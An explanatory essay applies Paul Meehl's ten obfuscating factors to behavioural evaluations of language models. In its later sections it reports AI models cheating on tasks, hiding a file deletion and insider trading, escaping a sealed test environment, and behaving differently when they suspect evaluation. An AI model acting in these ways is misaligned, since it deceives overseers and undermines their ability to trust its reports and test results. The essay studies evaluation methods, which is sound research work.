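# Meehl's ten obfuscating factors and research on the behaviour of language models

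## What Meehl argued in 1990

Psychologists usually judge a theory by gathering the published studies that tested it and counting how many supported it. In *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable* (1990), the American psychologist Paul Meehl argued that in much of psychology, readers can learn almost nothing from such a summary, because ten separate influences distort the record by unknown amounts.

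A review article in the *Psychological Bulletin* prompted the paper. It covered the research on a theory of personality proposed by an old friend of Meehl's. Meehl thought the reviewer competent and scrupulously fair, and the evidence was plentiful. Yet after reading the article, he couldn't tell whether the theory was refuted, well supported, or somewhere in between, or whether psychologists should amend it or abandon it. Colleagues at the University of Minnesota reported the same confusion after reading other reviews, so often that Meehl considered it almost the norm. In the paper, he set out to show that this confusion is the correct response to the evidence.

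Meehl (1920–2003) was a clinical psychologist who became known for a 1954 book showing that statistical formulas predict things like the best treatment for a patient at least as well as clinicians do. In the Association for Psychological Science's obituary, *In Appreciation*, a former student recalled a course Meehl built around the things that make good theories look bad and bad theories look good.

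Meehl had already made the complaint behind the paper in *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks* (1978), which observed that theories in fields like personality and social psychology are rarely either refuted or absorbed into settled knowledge. Instead, people lose interest in them. In Meehl's student days the journals were full of "level of aspiration", a construct that was supposed to explain everything from psychopathology to politics. By the 1970s some textbooks had dropped the phrase from the index. Meehl also cited the "risky shift", the idea that groups take bigger risks than individuals. A reviewer of 196 papers on it from the 1960s concluded that the original question was still open after ten years of research.

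### Significance tests, and what they test

Most studies in such a literature rest on a significance test. Meehl (1967), in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics*, explained the procedure with a simple case. A researcher wants to know whether girls have higher IQs than boys, tests 100 of each, and finds that the girls average five points more. Girls in general may score higher, or the researcher may have happened to pick some unusually bright girls and some boys who scored below their usual level that day.

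To choose between these, the researcher starts from the null hypothesis, which is that there is no difference in the whole population, and works out how often samples of this size would show such a gap anyway. IQ tests normally have a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread around their average) of 15 points. With that spread, chance alone would put the girls five or more points ahead in about one study in a hundred. Psychologists conventionally call a result significant when this probability is below 5 per cent, or sometimes 1 per cent. They then reject the null hypothesis and conclude that the difference is real. Researchers usually expect a difference in one direction, so in practice the hypothesis they try to reject also includes the possibility that girls score lower than boys.

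A researcher may reject a null hypothesis that is true (a Type I error) or fail to reject one that is false (a Type II error). The 5 per cent threshold limits how often Type I errors happen. Statistical power is the probability of getting a significant result when an effect of a stated size exists. If girls really did lead by five points, a study with 100 children in each group would detect the difference about three times in four, and a study with 25 in each group about one time in three. Larger samples, better designs and more reliable measurements all raise power.

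Meehl worried about the next step, from the numbers to the theory. "Girls score higher than boys" is a statistical hypothesis, a claim about measured quantities. A substantive theory is a claim about causes or inner processes, such as Freud's account of dreams, or Meehl's own conjecture that an inherited defect of the nervous system underlies schizophrenia. Showing that many patients with schizophrenia are bad at rapid alternating movements supports a statistical hypothesis, but it is far from establishing the inherited defect, because quite different theories might predict the same clumsiness.

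Meehl noticed that psychologists tend to treat a tiny probability attached to the null hypothesis, say one in a thousand, as if it made the theory 99.9 per cent certain. No competent psychologist would deny, if asked, that rejecting the null hypothesis is different from confirming the theory.

Meehl did not expect any theory in these fields to be simply true, so the question was how close a theory is to the truth, which is called its verisimilitude. The concept goes back to the philosopher Karl Popper, whose own formal proposals for it were technically inadequate, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Meehl used the word informally, and the argument about the ten factors doesn't depend on a formal definition. Reviewers often offer as evidence of verisimilitude what Meehl called a box score, a count of the studies that support a theory against those that do not. A box score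 gives successful and failed predictions equal weight, which is suspect on logical grounds alone. If a theory strictly implies a prediction, a failure shows that the theory is false, but a success doesn't show that it is true, since other theories may imply the same prediction.

### Why better measurement can make a test easier

Meehl pointed out in 1967 that more precise research makes tests of theories harder to pass in physics but easier to pass in much of psychology.

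A physical theory typically predicts a number, which serves as the null hypothesis, so the physicist is trying to reject the theory itself. In an invented example, a quantity could lie anywhere between 0 and 100, and the theory predicts 50. If the instruments are accurate only to within 10 units, any result from 40 to 60 counts as agreement, and a theory with no connection to reality has about a one in five chance of passing. If they are accurate to within one unit, the chance drops to one in fifty.

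A theory in soft psychology typically implies only that one group will score higher than another, and researchers count rejecting "no difference" as support for it. But the difference between two groups of people is practically never exactly zero, because that would require all the influences on the trait to balance perfectly. Meehl imagined one urn full of theories and another full of experiments. Someone draws one of each at random, arbitrarily labels one group "experimental", and declares the theory confirmed if that group scores higher. With very small samples, this procedure would yield a significant "confirmation" a little more than 5 per cent of the time, and the rate would climb towards one half as statistical power increased. Meehl compared taking such a result as support to being impressed by a meteorological theory that correctly predicts rain on 17 April in a place where it rains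 on half the days in April.

In *OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman admits that he had read the 1967 paper many times without noticing its comparison with physics, which Meehl had put in italics in the first paragraph. Gelman had skimmed the paper as one more attack on significance tests.

A commenter on Gelman's post rightly objected that predictions of direction can fail, and that if the truth lies on the other side, more data will make the failure plainer. A directional test is therefore worth something when the opposite result was a real possibility. But a worthless theory will still pass at least half the time, and more often where common sense would have picked the direction anyway. Serlin and Lapsley, in *Rationality in Psychological Research*, tried to repair the test itself with what they called the good-enough principle, which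 requires the researcher to state in advance how close to a predicted value is close enough.

### The thesis and its limits

The thesis of 1990 is narrower than the title of the paper suggests. Meehl confined it to research that meets three conditions together:

- The theory belongs to a "soft" area, chiefly clinical, counselling, personality or social psychology.
- The data are correlational, meaning that the researcher measures people as they come and does not assign them at random to different treatments.
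- Support for the theory consists in rejecting a null hypothesis, because the theory is too weak to yield a number.

Meehl counted experiments as correlational, and applied his criticism to them in full, when they tested whether a treatment affects people differently depending on a trait they already have. Suppose a researcher has a theory about how introverts and extraverts differ in their need for company under stress. The researcher tells some randomly chosen students, falsely, that they have failed an exam, then has all the students make up stories about pictures and scores the stories for signs of wanting company. Random assignment can show whether the bad news changes the stories. But the theory is about whether it changes them differently in introverts and extraverts, which statisticians call an interaction. The researcher did not assign students to be introverts or extraverts, so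 a difference between the two groups could be due to something else that tends to accompany introversion.

Meehl seems to have grown more cautious about pure experiments. In 1967 Meehl argued that almost any manipulation has some small effect on almost any performance, so the argument applied to experiments too, though less strongly. For example, people who memorise nonsense syllables amid a faint smell of peppermint recall them better when the smell is present. By 1990 Meehl restricted the thesis to correlational work, but mentioned that several graduate students and the psychologist David Lykken, a colleague at Minnesota, thought this too conservative.

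Meehl's argument doesn't apply to purely practical predictions. A clinician can check whether a certain response to the Rorschach inkblots predicts suicide risk without relying on any theory of the mind. Fertiliser trials are also exempt, because "this fertiliser raises the yield" is both the statistical result and nearly the whole theory.

### The form of a test

Within those limits, Meehl wrote the logic of a test as a formula:

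T · A₁ · A₂ · Cₚ · Cₙ → (O₁ ⊃ O₂)

The dots mean "and", the arrow means "entails", and the horseshoe means "if … then". T is the substantive theory, here the one about introverts, extraverts and company. A₁ and A₂ are auxiliary theories, which the prediction needs but nobody set out to test. Here they are that news of a failed exam makes students anxious and that stories about pictures reveal a wish for company. There may be more than two auxiliary theories. Cₚ is the ceteris paribus clause (Latin for "other things being equal"), the assumption that nothing left out of the theory pushes systematically against the predicted effect. Cₙ is the assumption that the researcher set up the experimental conditions as the published article describes. The observations are on the right. If a student has a given level of introversion and has heard the bad news (O₁), the stories will show a certain change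 (O₂).

A failed prediction therefore shows only that *something* on the left is false, which may or may not be T. A successful prediction strongly supports T only if O₂ would have seemed improbable, given O₁, to someone who had never heard of the theory. Meehl took this requirement from Popper and called it theoretical risk. Predicting only that a difference will not be zero involves very little of this risk.

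### The ten factors

Meehl listed ten "obfuscating factors", in this order:

1. Loose derivation chain: the steps from the theory to the prediction rely on premises that nobody has stated.
2. Problematic auxiliary theories: the stated assumptions are often about as doubtful as the theory under test.
3. Problematic ceteris paribus clause: something outside the theory works against the predicted effect in some of the subjects.
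4. Experimenter error: researchers or their assistants make mistakes, or unintentionally slant how they treat subjects and record results.
5. Inadequate statistical power: the study is too small to detect reliably the effect that the theory implies.
6. Crud factor: almost any two measured traits correlate to some extent, whatever theory the researcher has in mind.
7. Pilot studies: researchers run small trial versions of a study, pursue the promising ones and leave the rest unpublished.
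8. Selective submission: researchers send significant results to journals more readily than null results.
9. Selective editing: editors and referees prefer significant results as well.
10. Detached validation claim: an author cites modest evidence that a test measures a trait, and from then on treats the test as simply valid.

Loose derivations, doubtful auxiliary theories, a false ceteris paribus clause, experimenter error and low statistical power tend to make good theories look bad, since each can produce a failed prediction from a theory that is close to the truth. The crud factor, pilot studies, and selective submission and publication of results tend to make poor theories look good. A detached validation claim can have either effect, depending on what else the test measures, and researchers often can't tell which in a given study.

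Meehl described the effects of the ten factors as usually sizeable, opposed, variable and unknown, and his argument depends on the combination. If the factors all pushed in one direction, a reader could at least discount every literature in the same direction. Someone could also measure the factors once and correct for them if their sizes were the same in every field. As things stand, a good theory tested in weak studies and a worthless theory helped by the crud factor can end up with similarly mediocre box scores. Meehl insisted that he meant the thesis literally, and he distinguished it from the quibbles about non-normal data and one-tailed tests that an earlier generation of statisticians liked to raise.

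The paper's evidence that the factors are sizeable is uneven. Meehl had large data sets for the crud factor. He inferred from shows of hands at lectures that almost all psychologists run pilot studies. His evidence for selective submission was conversations with colleagues and students, none of whom claimed to be even-handed, and he admitted that he had found no hard data on editors. Some of this vagueness is compatible with Meehl's thesis, which includes the claim that the factors' effects are unknown. But the thesis also includes the claim that the factors are sizeable, so anyone who showed that most of the ten are small in a particular field would have answered Meehl for that field.

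## Which language model evaluations the argument covers

Meehl wrote about research on people, but much of the research on language models now looks similar. In a behavioural evaluation, researchers give a model prompts or tasks and score what it does to learn about its dispositions, such as a tendency to flatter users or to cheat on hard tasks. The names of these dispositions mostly come from personality and social psychology, and theories about them rarely yield a numerical prediction. Meehl never defined a "soft" area precisely, but if the study of honesty in people counts as soft, the study of honesty in chatbots probably should too.

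Whether an evaluation meets Meehl's other two conditions (correlational data, and support that consists in rejecting a null hypothesis) depends on how the researchers set it up. The following division isn't Meehl's own, though it follows from the conditions:

- Practical comparisons: researchers give many models the same tasks and publish a score for each.
- Prompt experiments: researchers vary the prompt and compare how the same model behaves under each version.
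- Cross-model correlations: researchers check whether the models that score high on one measure also score high on another.
- Trait-dependent experiments: researchers vary the prompt, but their theory is about how the effect differs between models with more or less of some trait, such as size or capability.

### Practical comparisons, and what people make of them

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security startup launched in December 2026, is a public record of how 78 model releases did on safety tests. One test measures reward hacking, which means getting a good score by a trick instead of doing the task properly. Gray Swan puts 20 models through 25 scenarios and publishes the share of runs in which each model cheated. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a scenario in which an agent has to free up space in shared file storage.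 One agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and didn't report it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. According to Faisal, xAI's Grok 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the two worst rates, at 50.9 per cent and 62.8 per cent.

A company that wants an agent to look after its servers can use these figures without a theory of why one model cheats more than another, just as a farmer can use the results of a fertiliser trial. Meehl's argument does not apply to this use. The figures still have limits. The figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 is 4.1 per cent, with a wide confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8, although the difference from Gemini 3.8 Flash is still clear. The company's tasks may also differ from Gray Swan's, which raises the question of whether the result holds outside the study. The US standards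 agency NIST (2025) calls this question external validity.

People seldom use the cheating scores only for a practical comparison of models. Cawley (2026) claims in the headline *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that such cheating is a sign of worse behaviour when more is at stake. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, said that buyers want to know "there is reasonable alignment in there by default". His words "in there" imply that alignment (roughly, having the aims that the developers intended) is something inside the model, which the cheating rate reveals. That is a substantive theory, and anyone who reads the scores this way is predicting that models which cheat more on these 25 scenarios will also behave worse in quite different situations. The cheating rate is then one of the two variables in a correlation across models.

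The theory may be right, but it needs its own evidence. Many people who take pens home from the office would never embezzle. Faisal cites research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. This is evidence about the effects of teaching a model to cheat, but it doesn't establish that, among finished models from different companies, those with low cheating rates behave better in general. A developer might get a low rate by training against this particular kind of cheating. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains more broadly that it is hard to tell whether companies have simply taught their models to game alignment benchmarks. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which stops developers from training on them but not on similar ones.

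The tracker's results are mixed on this point. Google's newest Gemini models cheated more than the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but they were among the hardest to fool with indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. This doesn't refute a general disposition to cheat, since resisting an attacker may be more of a skill than a disposition. But the results don't give a single ranking of models from safe to unsafe.

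### Prompt experiments

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) gave 22 models the same 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. One was a baseline, and another told the model to solve the task legitimately and not to search the internet for the solution. The harshest listed the prohibited behaviours and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0 per cent under the baseline to 8.5 per cent under the harshest prompt.

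Kouremetis gave every prompt to every model on every task, so existing differences between the models can't explain the fall. Meehl exempted pure experiments from the crud factor for this reason. Prompt experiments are purer than almost any experiment in psychology, because a researcher can give a model the same task again in a new conversation, with no memory of the earlier attempt.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) used a similar design with a more dependable measure. Efroni planted loopholes in coding tasks in a way that lets a program detect when a model uses one, without a person or another language model as judge. Efroni then varied how much the prompts told the model about the loophole, partly to find out whether a prompt can also prevent tricks that its writer didn't anticipate.

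The exemption is only partial. A language model computes the probability of each next word from all the text before it, so two different prompts will practically never produce exactly the same rate of cheating, even if they differ only by a comma. This is close to Meehl's example of the smell of peppermint. Given enough runs, a worthless theory about which wording produces less cheating would pass about half the time, as in Meehl's example of the two urns.

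Meehl called Lykken's case for extending the thesis to experiments strong but not persuasive. The case looks stronger for language models than for people, because researchers can easily add runs and so detect tiny effects. But they can also estimate the size of such effects by measuring how much the rate of a behaviour changes under rewordings that are irrelevant under the theory. It would be surprising if such rewordings alone lowered a cheating rate from 33.0 per cent to 8.5 per cent.

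### Theories about differences between models

Researchers can choose a model's prompt, but they can't assign a finished model its size or developer. When a theory is about differences between existing models, the difference of interest is confounded with every other difference in size, training data, developer and release date.

Gray Swan also scores models for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Gemini 4 Hydrogen has a cheating rate of 18.6 per cent and a sycophancy score of 17.0 per cent. Someone who thinks that both come from a general tendency to please whoever is judging the model could correlate the two scores across models, and claim support for that theory if the correlation is significantly above zero. That study would meet all three of Meehl's conditions. Differences in general capability might produce the correlation even if there were no such tendency.

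Trait-dependent experiments are easier to mistake for the exempt sort. In Kouremetis's experiment, stricter prompts made four of the 22 models cheat more. One possible explanation is that capable models get ideas for cheating from a list of forbidden tricks. Kouremetis chose the prompts but not how capable the models were, so the criticism applies to this explanation in full, as it does to Meehl's theory about introverts and extraverts under stress. There is also less to explain than it seems. Kouremetis audited 1,518 runs, one for each combination of model, task and prompt, so a single extra case of cheating raises a model's rate under a given prompt by more than four percentage points.

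A developer can train two copies of one model to differ in a trait and then compare them. Because the developer has assigned the trait, the study is a true experiment. Psychologists can't do this with a trait such as introversion, because they can't raise the same child once as an introvert and again as an extravert.

### When "support" means that it happened

Many evaluations use no significance test, so they do not meet Meehl's third condition if it is read literally. In these studies, support for a theory often means that a behaviour occurred. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) criticise research on AI "scheming" (the covert, strategic pursuit of goals that people did not intend) partly for this reason. They compare this research with the attempts of the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language.

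The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. The researchers recorded combinations like this without working out how often apt ones would occur by chance. Enthusiasm for this research collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between the chimpanzee Nim and his trainers and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see.

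Summerfield and colleagues complain that the scheming literature relies on anecdotes, often lacks hypotheses and control conditions, has weak or unclear theories, and goes too far in its interpretations, though they allow that not every complaint applies to every paper. They say many studies in effect compare a model with perfect behaviour and count any deviation as a finding. But a model's answers are partly random, so it will sometimes slip without any bad intent. In a study of chess, OpenAI's o3 model tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74 per cent of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept was cheating. The same study also counted merely unexpected moves as hacks, though the model could simply have been playing badly.

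They suggest a check on the studies in which a model vacillates between its assigned goal and an order to shut down. A researcher could tell a model to recommend one dessert, mention that another is better, and see whether it vacillates in the same way. If it does, the original result seemed sinister only because the scenario involved a shutdown.

The hypothesis that a model never misbehaves is even easier to reject than a null hypothesis of "no difference". If a model misbehaves in one run out of a hundred, there is about a 95 per cent chance of seeing it misbehave at least once in 300 runs. The number of models seen to misbehave at least once therefore grows with the number of runs, just as the number of significant differences grows with sample size in Meehl's 1967 argument. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports this kind of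 result in its title. The rates of cheating are more informative, though AISI treats them as lower bounds because the language model it used to label cheating in each run may have missed some cases.

One occurrence is enough for some purposes. Researchers who saw a model in an invented scenario hide its insider trading from a manager presented this as an existence proof and drew no conclusion about how likely such behaviour is in practice. Faisal recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from a sealed test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face, which is serious enough to matter without a significance test. An occurrence can even be good evidence for a theory, if predicting it put the theory at real risk. But when a theory predicts only that a model will sometimes do something it shouldn't, the test puts the theory at less risk than the directional predictions Meehl complained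 about, and this lower standard of support is no reason to exempt the study from the argument.

### Earlier applications

Some of the problems Summerfield and colleagues describe are on Meehl's list under other names. Trainers who cue a chimpanzee are committing experimenter error, and an unclear theory makes for a loose derivation chain. But Summerfield and colleagues mostly criticise things that make a claim look stronger than it is, while Meehl thought the distortions could also make a claim look weaker. They also ask for hypotheses and control conditions, which is good advice for prompt experiments. In cross-model correlations, however, a significance test would only bring the research up to the standard that Meehl was attacking.

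Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has done the most to introduce Meehl to people in machine learning. The mathematician Jeremy Kun reports that Recht spent three months in 2024 blogging about Meehl's 1989 lectures on the philosophy of science. *Ben Recht on Meehl's Philosophical Psychology* mentions that Recht added commentary relating them to today's computerised world. A reader's half-serious digest, *TLDR of Argmin's Summary of Half of the Meehl Lectures* (2024), summarises the early posts as "it's all Bayes and incentives": people weigh a result by what they already believe, and they discount it when they know what the researchers stood to gain. The digest stops after the fifth lecture, before the ten factors come up in the sixth to eighth. *Meehl III*, an episode of the podcast Nullius in Verba, discusses the factors as a problem for psychology. Recht (2025) wrote about Meehl's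 other main subject, statistical versus clinical prediction. Nobody appears to have applied the ten factors one by one to evaluations of language models.

### An example: deference to users

Suppose a researcher thinks that some language models have a general disposition to defer to users. The researcher gives thirty models an agreeableness questionnaire designed for people, with items such as "I try to avoid arguments". In separate conversations, invented users then tell each model a few hundred false things, for instance that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Another language model, acting as an LLM judge, decides whether each reply endorses the claim. The researcher predicts that, across models, the questionnaire score will correlate positively with the rate of endorsing false claims. In Meehl's notation:

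T · A₁ · A₂ · A₃ · Cₚ · Cₙ → (O₁ ⊃ O₂)

- T, the substantive theory: models differ in a general disposition to defer to users, and it affects their behaviour in many kinds of conversation.
- A₁, an auxiliary theory: a model's answers to the questionnaire reflect this disposition, and not just what a polite assistant usually says about itself.
- A₂, an auxiliary theory: a model that endorses a false claim is deferring to the user, and doesn't simply believe the claim.
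- A₃, an auxiliary theory: the judge can tell endorsement from politeness, for example when a reply opens with "Good point" and then corrects the user.
- Cₚ, the ceteris paribus clause: nothing else about the models works systematically against the correlation. It would be false if some companies had trained their models to be warm in manner but strict about facts, because those models would score high on the questionnaire and rarely endorse a false claim.
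- Cₙ, the conditions: the researcher tested the versions of the models that the paper names, with the prompts and settings it describes.
- O₁ and O₂, the observations: if one model scores higher than another on the questionnaire (O₁), it will tend to endorse more false claims (O₂).

The study compares existing models without manipulating them, and its theory is too weak to predict how large the correlation should be, so it meets all of Meehl's conditions. The prediction also puts the theory at little risk, since someone who had never heard of a general disposition to defer might well guess that models which describe themselves as agreeable tend to agree with people. If the correlation does not appear, the researcher can blame the questionnaire, the judge or the companies' training, and may well be right.

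## Loose derivations, auxiliary theories and "other things being equal"

The first three factors on Meehl's list all lie in the reasoning from a theory to its prediction, and each gives a researcher something other than the theory to blame when the prediction fails. They are easy to confuse. A derivation is loose when it depends on premises that nobody has stated. An auxiliary theory is problematic when the researcher has stated it but has no strong reason to believe it. The ceteris paribus clause is false when something the theory leaves out works against the predicted effect in a sizeable group of subjects.

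Meehl wrote out what follows logically from a failed prediction. The researcher observes O₁ without O₂, and can infer:

~(T · A₁ · A₂ · Cₚ · Cₙ)

The tilde means "not", so the formula denies that all the premises are true together. That is the same as:

~T ∨ ~A₁ ∨ ~A₂ ∨ ~Cₚ ∨ ~Cₙ

Here the wedge means "or". At least one premise is false, but we can't tell which by logic alone. If the derivation is loose, even this conclusion doesn't follow, because every premise in the formula may be true and the prediction may have failed because of a false premise that the formula leaves out.

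More data can settle only the statistical hypothesis. Meehl's diagram in *Causal and inferential relations between substantive theory, statistical hypothesis, and observational data* (2003), a handout for a talk, places the substantive theory one step further from the observations than the statistical hypothesis is. With a large enough sample, a researcher could be nearly certain that bad news affects the stories of introverts and extraverts in the same way, and still not know whether the theory or one of the other premises was wrong.

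### Introverts, extraverts and a false "F"

Meehl shows how these faults arise in a fairly ordinary study, using the example of introverts and extraverts who are falsely told that they got an "F" in an exam. The students tell stories about pictures in the Thematic Apperception Test (TAT), a projective test, in which psychologists try to infer people's wishes from how they interpret ambiguous material.

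The news is supposed to make the students anxious, but it may not do so in a student who is used to getting an "F". The stories are supposed to reveal how much a student wants company at that moment, but psychologists have long argued about whether the TAT can reveal such things. Meehl thought these two auxiliary theories were arguably as doubtful as the theory under test.

Students can differ in many ways without violating the ceteris paribus clause, and the significance test allows for differences that only add noise. The clause fails if the news also affects some students in another way that pushes their stories in the opposite direction. An "A" student may not believe the news, or may resent it because the marking must have been wrong. This student could be angry as well as anxious, and the anger could keep friendly people out of the stories. If the introverts in the class tend to get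 better marks, more of them will be angry, and their anger may hide a real increase in their need for company.

Meehl didn't list the unstated premises in this example, but some are easy to identify. The researcher has to assume that the wish for company sets in within minutes of the bad news, and that the other students in the room don't already satisfy it. The researcher also has to assume that students who want company tend to invent characters who want it too, though they could just as well invent characters who already have plenty of friends.

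The boundaries between the factors aren't sharp. Under the ceteris paribus clause, Meehl discussed a student who is used to failing, but the same student is also a counterexample to the auxiliary theory that the news causes anxiety. The choice of heading doesn't affect the logic, because a false premise undermines the derivation in the same way under either one.

### How doubt multiplies

In 1940 the psychologist Clark Hull and several colleagues published a book that tried to state every premise of a theory. The theory was about how people memorise nonsense syllables, and they wrote it in symbolic logic with the help of a mathematical logician. Some critics dismissed the logic as decoration. By 1990 the theory had largely been abandoned and few people read the book. But Meehl thought it had shown very clearly that a strict derivation needs a great many statements that most psychologists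 would take for granted, or wouldn't notice they were relying on. If that is true of a theory about nonsense syllables, it must be even more true of theories about emotion or motivation.

A researcher who follows Hull's example and states the premises of a loose derivation ends up with a longer list of auxiliary theories. Those theories may still be false, but stating them is progress because other people can now argue about them.

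The longer list also shows how quickly small doubts add up. If four independent premises each have a probability of 0.85, the probability that all four are true is 0.85⁴, or about 0.52. In his own example, Meehl gave the two auxiliary theories 0.85 each, the ceteris paribus clause 0.80, and the assumption that the researcher set up the conditions as described 0.90. Those values also multiply to about 0.52. Each premise is plausible, yet the chance that at least one is false is nearly one half. Two more unstated premises at 0.85 would lower the joint probability to 0.38.

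Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the premises are independent. Premises are often correlated, for example when a careless researcher gets several wrong at once. Without independence, the joint probability of four premises that each have a probability of 0.85 could be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.85.

These numbers limit what anyone can learn from one study. In a simple example, a reader starts out thinking a theory is as likely to be true as false. The prediction is certain to succeed if the theory and all four premises are true, and otherwise succeeds half the time. If the reader were sure of the premises, a failure would rule the theory out. If the premises have a joint probability of 0.52, a failure should lower the reader's confidence in the theory only from 50 to about 32 per cent, and a success should raise it to about 60 per cent.

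### Saving a theory by blaming something else

One might object that this reasoning lets anyone save any theory, because its supporters can always blame a failed prediction on the auxiliary theories. *The meaning of significance in data testing* (Perezgonzalez, 2015) lists two opposite errors among common mistakes: taking a significant result to show that the methods were sound, and blaming a non-significant result on bad methods. A researcher who makes both mistakes will never count any result against a theory.

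Part of the objection is correct. The philosopher Imre Lakatos's account of science deals with causal theories, and Rubin (2025) points out that Lakatos conceded that nobody can refute such theories by logic alone. Meehl accepted this. In *Appraising and Amending Theories* (1990), he asked when it is reasonable to keep defending a theory after its predictions have failed.

Lakatos distinguished the hard core of a theory from a protective belt of less central claims and assumptions. When a prediction fails, a defender keeps the core and blames something in the belt. They may say, for example, that the measuring instrument was faulty, that the ceteris paribus clause was false, or that the report of the failure was mistaken. Meehl knew of no strict rules for choosing between these explanations. But he held that such a defence is worth the trouble only if the theory already has "money in the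 bank", meaning that it has predicted things that would otherwise be very strange coincidences.

A theory of the weather gets no credit for predicting that it will rain in April. It gets more if it correctly names the five days on which rain will fall, and a great deal if it also gives the right amounts. A theory that predicts a correlation between 0.1 and 0.3 and narrowly misses, with a result of 0.4, deserves more credit than one that correctly predicts only a positive correlation. Popper's example of a risky prediction that succeeded was the 1919 test of Einstein's theory of gravity, which predicted that starlight would bend. In the passage quoted in *Heads I win, tails you lose?*, Popper stresses that the results everybody would have expected before Einstein would have refuted the theory.

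Newton's theory of gravity had a long record of successful predictions by the time astronomers noticed that Uranus was straying from its predicted path. They kept the theory, gave up the assumption that they knew all the planets, and calculated where another one would have to be. In 1846 they found Neptune close to that position. Mercury strayed as well, and some astronomers predicted another planet inside its orbit, but nobody found one. Einstein's theory of general relativity eventually explained the discrepancy.

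Meehl also required that an amendment fit the core of the theory and lead to new predictions, at least some of which come true. The new planet proposed near Uranus met this requirement, unlike the one proposed near Mercury. Someone who excuses a failure in one group of subjects must also explain why the excuse doesn't undermine the theory's successes in other groups, or they are doing what Meehl called gerrymandering.

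By this standard, few theories in soft psychology have a good enough record to justify defending them when a prediction fails, since correctly predicting that a difference won't be zero adds almost nothing to a theory's record. A theory with no record may still be true and have failed only because of a bad questionnaire, but there is little reason to spend years finding out. Theories about the dispositions of language models are mostly in the same position. For example, the researcher who predicted that agreeable models would endorse more false claims found no correlation, and blamed companies for training their models to be warm but strict about facts. That excuse would have some merit if the researcher then predicted that the correlation would appear in versions of the models saved before that training, and it did.

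### When a wrong answer doesn't mean a missing ability

Many tests of language models rely on the auxiliary theory that a model with an ability will show it in the test. Developmental psychologists have long argued about the same assumption in children. A young child may fail a reasoning test because the question was confusing or required remembering too many things at once. Psychologists call these extra difficulties task demands.

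Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested open models of the time in more and less demanding ways. In one of their puzzles, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3. In the more demanding version, the model had to write out an answer. In the less demanding one, Hu and Frank compared the probabilities the model assigned to the right and tempting answers. They tested grammar similarly, either by asking the model which of two sentences was more correct or by checking whether it gave the grammatical one a higher probability.

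Models did worse on the demanding versions, and the gap was largest for those with fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) or less training. So the auxiliary theory was furthest from the truth for the weakest models. Someone who used only demanding tests might conclude that an ability appears when models reach a certain size, even though smaller models already had some of it and failed because of the test format.

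The models in that study are now far out of date, but the way a researcher asks a question still affects the result. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They showed each model transcripts of both and asked questions such as whether the interaction seemed to have arisen naturally. An earlier study had picked five questions that worked well for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and used them for every model. Li and colleagues instead started from twenty questions and searched for the best set of up to five for each model.

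They found that questions chosen because they worked well on one model could do little better than chance on another. They measured this as the probability that a random transcript of a test scores higher than a random transcript of real use, so guessing would give 0.5. A fixed set of questions understated a model's ability by up to 0.08, which is large given that the twelve models in the main study ranged only from 0.76 to 0.89. A ranking based on one set of questions may therefore partly reflect which models the questions suited.

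Li and colleagues also found that the scores depended on which model had produced the transcripts of real use, which researchers had naturally assumed were a neutral standard of comparison. The model's identity accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in the scores, enough to change the order of the models being ranked. Every model that judged the transcripts rated those from Anthropic's Claude models as more like real use.

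Choosing questions separately for each model makes the auxiliary theory more plausible but doesn't prove it. A high score shows that a model can recognise tests, but a low score may only mean that nobody has found the right question. The assumption that a questionnaire or an LLM judge measures what its name suggests is another auxiliary theory, and Meehl listed that problem separately.

### Models that suspect a test

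UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being evaluated. Theories about a model's dispositions rarely mention evaluation awareness, so anyone who bases a prediction on one of these theories is assuming that it makes no systematic difference to what the model does.

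Li and colleagues describe two ways that assumption could be false. A model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because nothing it does in a simulation has real consequences. Which of these violates the ceteris paribus clause depends on the theory, since the first works against a prediction that the model will scheme and the second against a prediction that it will be careful.

Researchers could still compare models with one another if the suspicion affected them all equally, but models differ in how well they recognise tests. In Li and colleagues' results, the newest model from each of the big companies recognised them better than its predecessors. Suppose that more capable models are more inclined to scheme, but are also better at recognising tests and behave well when they do. The models most inclined to scheme, the counterpart of Meehl's angry "A" students, would then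 show it least in tests, and the predicted correlation could vanish or even reverse.

There is good evidence that signs of a test can change what models do. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026), a broad range of models judged scenarios about starting a war. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" before a scenario changed which facts about it drove the models' judgments. A model could therefore get the same total safety score for different reasons, and anyone who records only that score would miss the difference.

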